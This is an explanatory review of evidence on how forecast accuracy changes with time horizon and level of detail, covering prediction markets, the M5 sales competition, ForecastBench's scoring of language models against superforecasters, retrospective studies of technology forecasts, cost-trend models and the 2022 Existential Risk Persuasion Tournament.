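In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang studied more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 American presidential campaign. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, 93% of the markets on PredictIt, a smaller exchange, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. These percentages give only a rough comparison of the exchanges, because they offered different contracts and many of the results depended on the same national swing.

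Clinton told DL News that accuracy wasn't the main point. Prices for the same outcome, such as who would win the presidency, differed consistently between exchanges, and their daily changes were largely unrelated. If campaign news had been moving the prices, they should have moved together. Bell finds that Kalshi's and Polymarket's final prices are strongly correlated across elections. This doesn't contradict Clinton and Huang, because both exchanges can price safe seats as safe even when their daily price changes are unrelated.

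*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* cites earlier research on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, which found that election prices were more accurate than polls at long horizons. But a poll records how people would vote today, so it is a weak benchmark months before an election.

Economic contracts face stronger competition, because professional forecasters and financial markets cover the same events. *Wisdom of Crowds Rise of Prediction Markets* (2026) cites research by Gürkaynak and Wolfers on "economic derivatives", an earlier market that lasted only a few years. They judged its forecasts "remarkably well calibrated" and modestly better than surveys. According to Asterisk, however, today's contracts on interest rates and inflation mostly repeat what futures prices and economists already indicate, though they react faster.

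Karvetski, in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, compared Polymarket with Good Judgment's panel of superforecasters on 25 interest-rate decisions by the American, European, British and Japanese central banks. He scored their probabilities of a rise, a hold and a cut on each day for which both had forecasts. The superforecasters did better, averaging 0.135 to Polymarket's 0.159 over 1,756 daily forecasts, and they had the better score on 76% of days. When each meeting counted equally, the scores were 0.102 and 0.126.

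Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, so the company has an interest in the result. The design is still better than most, because both sides forecast the same questions on the same days. The main weakness is that the 1,756 daily scores cover only 25 outcomes, some of them driven by the same inflation. If the comparison used raw prices, a formula might also be able to correct part of Polymarket's deficit.

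Both sides scored worse when the average counted every day equally, which gives more weight to meetings with a long run of forecasts. Early forecasts may have been less accurate, but those meetings may also have been harder to predict.

### Beyond a year

None of these studies measures accuracy separately for prices more than a year before the outcome. Le's longest band includes all prices more than a month out, and the Kalshi trades begin only in July 2021. Some of Page and Clemen's markets ran for up to 649 days, but they report calibration only for two groups, contracts with more than 100 days left and contracts with fewer.

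Recent data also leave out many long contracts because they have not yet settled. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe point out that a purchase in January 2024 had more than two years to settle before their data ended, while one in March 2026 had a few weeks at most, so the recent purchases they could score were on questions that settled quickly. Leaving out unsettled questions can also make events look more common than they are, as Lehmann found on Metaculus.

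Page and Clemen conclude that markets on events a year or more away will produce either a biased price or none. In their model, the problem becomes severe over longer periods. Suppose traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest. A dollar in five years is then worth 78 cents today, so even someone certain that an event won't happen should pay no more than 78 cents for a "no" contract. She would not sell a "yes" for less than 22 cents, and a buyer at that price would have to think the chance was above 28%. If nobody does, no trade takes place.

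Real traders can sell before the outcome, and some trade for fun or to influence what others think. Page and Clemen did see trades at prices that their model rules out. But people with motives other than profit would then be setting the price of a five-year contract at 10 cents, and nobody has enough settled contracts of that length to estimate the usual true probability at that price. Paying interest on traders' stakes would remove much of the problem, if the rate competed with their other uses for the money.

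## Competitions that fix the horizon and the level of detail

It is hard to tell how fast accuracy falls on websites and markets because people choose the questions there. Forecasting competitions avoid this problem because the organisers pick the quantities, the dates and the level of detail, and every entrant has to forecast all of them. Entrants can't hide any loss of accuracy on distant or finely detailed quantities by skipping them.

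The best-known forecasting competitions are the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run since 1982. Entrants receive the past values of many time series and forecast the next values, which the organisers hold back. The first competition had 1,001 series and the fourth, in 2018, had 100,000. Simple methods did as well as complex ones in the first three, and averaging the forecasts of several methods improved accuracy in every competition. The second, from 1987 to 1989, let five entrants adjust their forecasts using inside company information and their knowledge of the economy, but this did not make the forecasts more accurate.

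### Twelve levels of detail

The fifth competition, M5, ran from March to June 2020 and used daily sales at Walmart. Entrants had more than five years of data on 3,049 products in ten stores across three US states, along with prices and a calendar of events (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). They forecast how many units of each product each store would sell on each of the next 28 days. The organisers then added up these forecasts by store, state, department and so on, up to the total for all ten stores, which gave 42,840 series at 12 levels. Forecasts at levels closer to a single product in a single store are more specific, but they cover the same period and the same underlying sales.

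The score for each series is the forecast's root mean squared error divided by that of a simple benchmark on the earlier data. The benchmark predicts that each day's sales will equal the previous day's. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 means the two errors were equal. Within each level, products that brought in more money counted for more.

The table shows seven of the levels. The weekday rule repeats the sales from the same day in the last week of data. Exponential smoothing averages past sales with more weight on recent days, and the version used here also allows for the weekly pattern. It had the best overall score of the 24 standard methods that the organisers ran for comparison. The last column shows how much smaller the winner's error was than exponential smoothing's, calculated from the published scores.

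| Sales of | Series | Weekday rule | Exponential smoothing | Winner | Winner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, all stores | 1 | 0.560 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| Each state | 3 | 0.673 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 40% |
| Each department | 7 | 0.708 | 0.557 | 0.365 | 34% |
| Each store | 10 | 0.718 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Each department in each store | 70 | 0.888 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| Each product, all stores | 3,049 | 1.223 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
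| Each product in each store | 30,490 | 1.176 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |

The winner, a South Korean undergraduate named YeonJun Im, averaged several machine-learning models for each series. His lead and those of the other top teams almost disappeared at the level of single products. On average, the top 50 teams beat exponential smoothing by 40% on the overall total and by 3% at the three finest levels.

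The competition's rules probably explain part of this pattern. The single series for total sales counted as much as all 30,490 series at the finest level combined, so entrants had good reason to focus on totals. The top 50 teams also owe some of their lead to luck, since they were the best of 5,507 on one set of 28 days. Only 415 teams beat exponential smoothing, and more than half of all teams did worse than the no-change forecast. Teams that did well at one level did not always do well at another. For example, the runner-up ranked first among the top 50 on sales by state but 48th on sales of single products in single stores.

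Scores at different levels are not directly comparable, because each series is scored against its own no-change forecast. That is why the winner appears to do better on a product in one store (0.884) than on the same product across all stores (0.966). Noise also limits how good a score can get. If a product's sales vary randomly around a steady average, a forecaster who knows that average misses only because of the noise in tomorrow's sales. The no-change forecast's error also includes the noise in today's sales, so it is typically √2 times as large, and the best possible score is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Exponential smoothing scored 0.915 at the finest level, so even a perfect method might not have had much room to improve on it.

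### Why errors cancel in a total

Suppose each of 100 products sells 10 units a day on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A forecast of 10 units for one product will typically miss by 50%. If the products' sales vary independently, their variances add, so total sales have a variance of 100 × 25 = 2,500 and a standard deviation of 50. A forecast of 1,000 units for the total will typically miss by only 5%, because products that sell more than expected offset products that sell less.

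Now add a shock that all the products share, such as bad weather, which moves all sales up or down by the same percentage. If this shock has a standard deviation of 10%, the typical percentage error for a total of *n* products is

√(0.5² / *n* + 0.1²)

This comes to 51% for one product, 11% for 100 products and 10% for 10,000. Adding products shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second. Totals are easier to forecast only to the extent that the errors in their parts are independent.

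The same arithmetic helps explain why the best M5 teams gained most on totals. A forecaster who knows the shared shock in advance cuts her error on the total of 100 products from 11% to 5%, but her error on one product only from 51% to 50%. Entrants could predict some of Walmart's shared shocks because they knew the dates of holidays and the days when each state let people spend food benefits. When the organisers added this information to an exponential smoothing model, its error fell by about 25% on total sales and 3% on departments within stores, but hardly changed at the three product levels.

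### Accuracy over four weeks

Makridakis and colleagues also charted the top 50 teams' errors on each of the 28 days. At most levels the errors stayed roughly constant, and at some they fell slightly. At the three product levels, they rose significantly as the horizon lengthened. Makridakis and colleagues think this is because totals mostly follow a trend and a weekly pattern that last through the four weeks, whereas sales of single products are erratic and often zero.

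So how much accuracy fell with horizon depended on the level of detail, at least over a period this short. But M5 had only one test period, from 23 May to 19 June 2016, so each horizon fell on a single date. The eight-day forecast was for Memorial Day, an American public holiday, and errors were generally larger at weekends. The organisers would need to repeat the exercise from many starting days to separate the effect of the horizon from that of the date.

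### One question, eight dates

ForecastBench has many starting dates, as its organisers have published a new set of questions every two weeks, mainly to test language models. A program builds many of the questions from public data, using fixed templates (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). A question might be whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, whether a chess player's rating will be at least 1% higher, or whether a French weather station will record a warmer day than today. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of eight dates: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead, and one, three, five and ten years ahead.

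The other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and each question has only one forecast. Until a question resolves, ForecastBench scores its forecast against the latest market price or crowd forecast.

In July 2024, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered 200 of the questions, and the organisers took each group's median forecast. The table gives Brier scores for the first four dates combined. The simple rule in the last row assigns 50% to every data question and uses the market or crowd forecast for the rest. "Overall" is the average of the other two columns.

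| Forecaster | Data questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Simple rule | 0.250 | 0.073 | 0.162 |

The superforecasters were clearly the best on data questions, but on market questions they did no better than someone who copied the existing forecast. This may partly be because some market questions had not resolved, and copying today's price scores well if it is judged against next month's price.

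Karger and colleagues do not give separate scores for the 7-, 30-, 90- and 180-day forecasts, so their results don't show how fast accuracy fell. Their design could be used to measure this better than most, because each forecaster answers the same question for every date on the same day. The dates are also fixed, so a question cannot resolve yes early and distort its horizon, as happens on Metaculus. The first three-year forecasts come due in July 2027 and the first ten-year forecasts in July 2034.

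Raw Brier scores at each date would still be misleading, because a fixed threshold gets easier to cross as time passes. The index from earlier stands at 100 with no trend and has a standard deviation of 10 after one year. The chance that it will be at least 10 points higher is 2% after three months, 16% after one year and 31% after four. A forecaster who knows only these probabilities has expected scores of 0.022, 0.133 and 0.213. Her expected score is almost ten times worse at four years than at three months, although she has no skill at any horizon.

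Seasons complicate the comparison further. In the first round, forecasters had to say whether the weather station at Abbeville would be warmer on each date than on 21 July 2024. The answer was almost certain to be no at 180 days, on 17 January, but could easily have been yes or no at one week and one year, both in July. Accuracy on that question should therefore improve over the first six months and then worsen. A useful breakdown by horizon would need a skill score at each date, measured against a rule that accounts for the season and how much the quantity usually moves.

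ForecastBench also has some evidence on specificity. It pairs questions and asks models for the probability of each combination of answers, such as both happening or only the first. A forecaster with no information would give each of the four combinations 25% and get an average Brier score of 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% on a single question. Raw scores should therefore improve when pairs are included, even with no gain in skill.

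The human forecasters had not answered the paired questions, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their probabilities for the separate questions, as if the events were independent. With pairs included, the superforecasters' score on data questions improved from 0.118 to 0.091, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worsened from 0.138 to 0.154. If multiplying worked as well for Claude as for people, Claude would have scored better by multiplying its own separate answers. The models of 2024 seem to have been a good deal less skilled at questions that added a second condition.

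### Language models in late 2026

Models have improved greatly since then. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best models had better Brier scores than the crowd but were still well behind superforecasters. The public's median forecast ranked second on ForecastBench in 2024 but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Superforecasters still ranked first that autumn, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench.

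By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions. In a preliminary table of only data questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters.

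That preliminary table contains little evidence about long horizons. A system can appear on it about ten days after its first forecasts, when only the seven-day answers are known. It can appear on the main table after 50 days, when the 30-day answers are also known. Its record covers longer horizons only as it stays in the competition, so a new system's high rank mostly reflects how well it forecasts a few weeks ahead.

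The comparison with people is also indirect. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, while newer systems answer different ones. ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, the superforecasters' record now consists of 57 resolved market questions and 521 data questions. The 2024 paper counted 422 data questions for the first four dates, so the additional 99 are probably one-year forecasts. If so, the adjustment also has to correct for a difference in horizon between the superforecasters and the newest systems.

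Some of the objections in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* are fair, although the company has a commercial interest in the result. Many of the questions concern weather, sports and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. With new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the superforecasters by luck. The institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned to survey superforecasters again in the autumn of 2026.

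Metaculus's team contests avoid this problem because both sides answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from luck. The lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. This is stronger evidence that AI systems have caught up with the best people, at least on forecasts a few months ahead.

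The most direct evidence on longer horizons still comes from Lee and colleagues' simulated cities, where the models' errors on quantities such as population grew with the horizon. A simulated city follows the same rules throughout, but the real world may not over ten years.

### One-off events and changes of regime

M5's test period, in 2016, included Memorial Day, part of Ramadan and the basketball finals. These happen every year, so the earlier data showed how they affected sales. The test period included nothing like the pandemic that was disrupting shops around the world while the entrants worked on their forecasts.

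A shock like that adds the most error to forecasts that are normally the most accurate. Suppose an unforeseen lockdown cuts sales of all 100 products in the example by 30%. The typical error on the total rises from 5% of the forecast to about 30%, while the typical error on a single product rises only from 50% to 58%, because most of it was already random variation. Totals are therefore easy to forecast several weeks ahead only while the patterns that the products share stay the same.

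Many important events have no data series. Karger and colleagues give the example of whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years. ForecastBench includes such one-off events through its market questions, but these come from websites whose users decide what to ask. It also gives priority to the questions with the most trading, so the selection problem returns.

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which take the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse at these questions than the best superforecasters.

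Alexander's main example of a field where the usual methods fail is AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. One such miss is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But Alexander writes that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and errors in the same direction don't cancel out when averaged over many questions.

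## Technology forecasts ten to thirty years ahead

ForecastBench's first ten-year forecasts come due in 2034. Researchers who want to know sooner how well people foresee technology have to rely on old forecasts, many of which can't be checked. Muehlhauser contrasts a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which is precise enough to judge, with a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. What we now call the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the 1964 forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

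A forecast that was clear when written can also become unclear. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study for Open Philanthropy, checked hundreds of old forecasts and found some about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer exist, and others about gross national product, a term that had fallen out of use. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 was hard to check because the sources had no figures for that exact year and there is no agreed definition of a city.

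Muehlhauser lists other reasons why he learned little from past exercises. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so their calibration is unknown. There is usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with, and few forecasters had much incentive to be accurate, since nobody seems to have planned to check the results. The studies weren't designed to show which methods helped, and their questions often differ from the ones a grantmaker faces.

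### Scoring forecasts for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a famous list of 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast as "bingo", "okay", "not yet", "oops" or "what?". About 45% had an average rating of "okay" or better, which he counted as accurate. The experts rated "pervasive business use of computers" highly and human hibernation poorly.

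Albright's judges rated vague forecasts along with clear ones. They disagreed most about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit" and least about items such as satellite broadcasts to home receivers. Averaging hides these disagreements. If four judges say "okay" and four say "not yet", the forecast counts as a failure, though the judges may have disagreed only about what it meant.

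Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, tried to work out what probabilities that implied. Their book also has a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they should have given everything on the main list a probability above 83%. If so, they were far too confident. Tetlock's political experts seem less overconfident, since 73% of the events they called certain happened. Kahn and Wiener did write that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but a list of "very likely" innovations is hard to read as anything other than a set of predictions.

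About 80% of the list's forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. All the forecasts have the same 33-year horizon, so the results can't show how accuracy falls with time.

### A tolerance that grows with the horizon

Mullins also worked on *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study of about 300 technology forecasts. Both studies count a forecast as a success if the predicted event happened and the forecast date was off by no more than 30% of the horizon. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

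Fye and colleagues found that 38–39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14% at 11 years or more. They excluded horizons beyond 20 years as outliers. Of the nine features they examined, only the horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

Mullins looked only at horizons of ten years or more and found no decline in accuracy as the horizon lengthened. She took 769 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects from 16 reports by organizations such as NASA, the United Nations and the RAND Corporation. She could check 435 of them. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20.

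The allowance for error widens with the horizon, from three years either side for a ten-year forecast to nine for a 30-year forecast, so those flat success rates don't mean that forecasters dated distant events as precisely as near ones. If their dating errors had a standard deviation of three years at every horizon, their success rate would be 68% at ten years and 95% at 20. For the rate to stay level, the standard deviation would have to double when the horizon doubles.

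Mullins plotted the forecasts' dating errors, in years, and saw no trend with horizon, but the largest errors are missing from her plot. An event that hasn't happened has no dating error, and only 236 of the 423 forecasts in her statistical analysis had come true by any date. An event predicted for 2000 could also be at most 18 years late when she checked, because any event still to come counted as not having happened.

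The ten-year sample is also small, at 47 forecasts, so chance could have produced Mullins's figures even if the true success rate beyond 20 years were about 12 points lower than at ten. The choice of reports probably matters more. Mullins's technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, although all had horizons of ten years or more, while Fye and colleagues found a far lower rate beyond ten years. The same firm applied the same rule in both studies, so the choice of reports can evidently shift the result by as much as the horizon does.

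To deal with vague wording, Mullins's team wrote a lexicon that gave common phrases fixed meanings, and rated how much interpretation each forecast needed. About 41% needed a moderate amount or a lot. One forecast from 1964 said that armies would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but the bazooka, which dates from 1942, already fit that description, so the researchers assumed they had misunderstood the forecast. They dropped only eight forecasts as too vague, but 43% of the rest went unverified for lack of time or information, and nobody knows whether those were harder.

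Mullins's most quoted finding is that 48% of forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded, against 16% of those based on expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, while the trend forecasts came from three other reports on subjects such as the growth of cities, so the gap may reflect differences between the reports or their subjects more than between the methods. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and numerical methods are best at predicting when. Mullins's data don't fit this conclusion, because only about a third of the events predicted by experts had happened at all, against two-thirds of those predicted from numerical trends.

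Mullins estimates that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. She reports that every method beat this rate, but expert opinion succeeded less than 21% of the time, and her test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, not that it was better. Muehlhauser doesn't find the 21% estimate convincing. It assumes that predictions and events fall at random within fixed spans of years, which poorly approximates what an ordinary informed person would have predicted at the time.

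### Military technology in 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher figure, an average score of 0.76 out of 1. It covers 81 statements about military technology in 2020, taken from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1, giving partial credit to forecasts that were half right.

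Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to score, such as "growing role of information". They also removed caveats. When a source said that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they scored it as saying that the technology would be available. Removing caveats makes the forecasts clearer but bolder than their writers intended, and it means the scores do not measure calibration.

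Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, any advanced country had tested and qualified a working system, offered one for sale or used one, even experimentally. This is much more lenient than the 30% rule. If someone in 1995 forecast a weapon for 2020 and it appeared in 2001, they would count the forecast as a success and Mullins would count it as a failure. Kott and Perconti's result also depends on the measure, since 81% of statements were at least half right and 89% pointed to a promising line of research.

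| Study | Forecasts scored | Horizon | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Average rating of "okay" or better | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 in all | Up to 10 years | Date within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | (same study) | 11 years or more | Date within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 years or more | Date within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
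| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–29 years | Available somewhere by 2020 | 76% |

These percentages can't show how accuracy declines with time horizon, because the scoring rules and the difficulty of the forecasts differ as much as the horizons do. Kott and Perconti don't compare the forecasts with a simple rule either, and some of the 81 technologies may already have been well on the way in the 1990s.

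Information technology was easier to forecast, as it was on Kahn and Wiener's list. Statements about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and armour. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though Kott and Perconti say the reasons for it are far from obvious.

In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) recommend that NATO use such forecasts to guide its research. But they didn't count the technologies that appeared without anyone having forecast them, which they consider a serious limitation. For an army, missing a new weapon can be worse than expecting one that never comes. Their evidence supports using the forecasts to pick promising projects, but not to rule out surprises.

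### How errors grow when a trend continues

Albright argues that computing forecasts succeeded because costs were already falling and capabilities rising steadily in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well that works. They collected cost histories for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From every possible starting year, they averaged the previous five annual changes, extended that average up to 20 years ahead and compared the result with actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts and prevented them from choosing only the starting years that gave good results.

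They worked with the logarithm of cost, so that a given percentage fall is the same size whether the technology is cheap or expensive. Their basic model is a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock with mean zero and variance *s*². The forecaster doesn't know the true average change, so she estimates it from the last *m* changes and assumes it will continue.

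After *t* years, her forecast can be wrong for two reasons:

- **New shocks.** There have been *t* of them, and each one shifts the cost for good. The variances of independent shocks add up, so they contribute *ts*².
- **A wrong estimate of the average change.** The mean of *m* changes has a variance of *s*²/*m*. An estimate that is off by one point a year puts the forecast off by *t* points after *t* years, and squaring that gives *t*²*s*²/*m*.

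The shocks that distorted her estimate are in the past and independent of the new ones, so the two contributions add:

average squared error = *s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The table shows the results for *m* = 5, and the last column gives the multiplier for a forecaster with 33 past changes. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Years ahead | New shocks (*t*) | Wrong average (*t*²/5) | Multiplier of *s*² | Typical error compared with one year ahead | Multiplier with 33 past changes |
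|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 5.0 | 13 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 9.1 | 32 |

Over short horizons, most of the error comes from new shocks, and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of time. Once the horizon is longer than the record used for the estimate, most of the error comes from misestimating the average, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to time. A longer record therefore matters most for distant forecasts. For solar panels, where *s* is about 0.15, the formula implies that a forecast based on five changes will typically be wrong by a factor of 1.2 after one year and 2.3 after ten. With 33 changes, the ten-year factor is 1.7.

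The need to estimate the average also limits how sure a forecaster can be of the direction. In the earlier example of an index with a known upward drift, the probability of a rise approached 100%. If a forecaster has instead seen costs fall by about 10% a year over the last five changes, with shocks typical of solar, the probability that costs will be lower is 73% after one year, 85% after five and 91% after 20. It never exceeds 93%, because the typical error eventually grows in proportion to the expected fall.

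### What the formula assumes

The most important assumption is that the average rate of change stays constant. If the annual rate shifts by *d* just after the forecast, the average squared error after *t* years increases by (*td*)². Suppose solar's annual fall slowed from 0.10 to 0.05 on the logarithmic scale. After ten years, that would add 0.25 to an average squared error of 0.29 for the forecaster with 33 past changes, nearly doubling it. The formula does not account for such shifts, which caused errors in trend forecasts of AI in 2025 and 2026.

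The assumption of constant rates held up fairly well for the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied. Their forecast errors shrank as they included more past data, up to 16 changes, roughly as expected if rates are constant. If rates had drifted a lot, older data would have made the forecasts worse. Some technologies changed course abruptly, but not often or sharply enough to ruin the forecasts overall.

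The formula also wrongly assumes that the shocks are independent. Real squared errors grew with the horizon in much the same way as it predicts but were about twice as large, probably because an unusually good year tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a correlation between neighbouring years, and the revised model matched the errors at nearly every horizon. They chose the strength of the correlation to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is expected, but one value had to work for 20 horizons. The correction can matter a good deal for decisions. With independent shocks, the probability that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 is about 1%. With Farmer and Lafond's correlation, it is 5%.

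At the longest horizons, costs tended to fall slightly less than forecast. This evidence is thin because only nine of the 53 cost histories are long enough for a 20-year test. One of them, the cost of milk in the United States, covers 79 years and supplies about 45% of the 20-year forecasts. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight does not qualitatively change their results.

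A bigger concern is that they chose the 53 technologies by dropping any whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over its whole history, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the start of those histories couldn't have known which technologies to drop. The results are therefore a good guide to how far an improving technology will stray from its trend, but a worse guide to whether a new technology will improve at all.

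### Experts against trend models

Instead of extending a trend in time, forecasters can use Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than the time trend. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging them would cancel little of the error. Using Wright's law also requires a forecast of production.

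Both kinds of trend model have beaten expert judgment on energy costs. *Comparing expert elicitation and model based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* compares forecasts made from various past years with actual 2019 costs for six technologies. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, and the models' central forecasts were closer. The experts' ranges for 2030 are also generally narrower than the models', and may be too narrow given how often their earlier ranges missed.

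Nearly all the forecasts that Meng and colleagues judged, whether by experts or models, underestimated how much costs would fall, while Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts overestimated the fall. These results are compatible because most of Farmer and Lafond's histories are of chemicals, while Meng and colleagues judged energy technologies in a single year after a period of rapid progress. Their six technologies shared one decade of climate policy and cheap manufacturing, so they provide much less evidence than six independent tests would. Forecasts seem to err in the same direction for years at a time. Quartz reports another comparison in which offshore wind costs fell much faster than any of the 2014 forecasts examined, and *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) cites studies showing that many projections for solar and batteries are still too pessimistic.

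Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. They suspect that shared information, herding and vested interests bias experts, but still think expert opinion is worth using alongside trends.

Trend models also need past data to extend, and the technologies that people most want to forecast 20 years ahead often have none, as with the cost of human hibernation in 1967. Even where researchers can estimate how fast costs fall with production, they have to decide what counts as production. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of hydrogen electrolysers, found that equally defensible models gave materially different cost projections from the same learning rate, partly because the models differed in how much experience with one type of machine, or in one region, carried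 over to another.

When data are lacking, forecasters can ask experts about something they can judge better than future costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who ask experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation must be customized. They then look up how quickly costs fell for existing technologies of that type. Their projected ranges for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. This is encouraging, but a wide enough range would overlap with almost any cost, and the cost histories of all three technologies were already well known when the researchers ran the test.

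## The 2022 tournament on global risks and its forecasts of AI progress

Few of the old technology forecasts came with probabilities, and researchers seldom had a simple rule to compare them with. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, fixed both problems. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

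The tournament's 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with horizons from about two years to the end of the century. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Nobody can score those forecasts for decades, so the institute also asked questions that would resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050, to see whether people who are accurate on the earlier questions are also accurate on the later ones.

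The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive written arguments, yet few people changed their minds. Slow discussion may partly explain this. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time the details had faded from memory.

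### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Four of them were about how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects; QuALITY, questions about long passages of text; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

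| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

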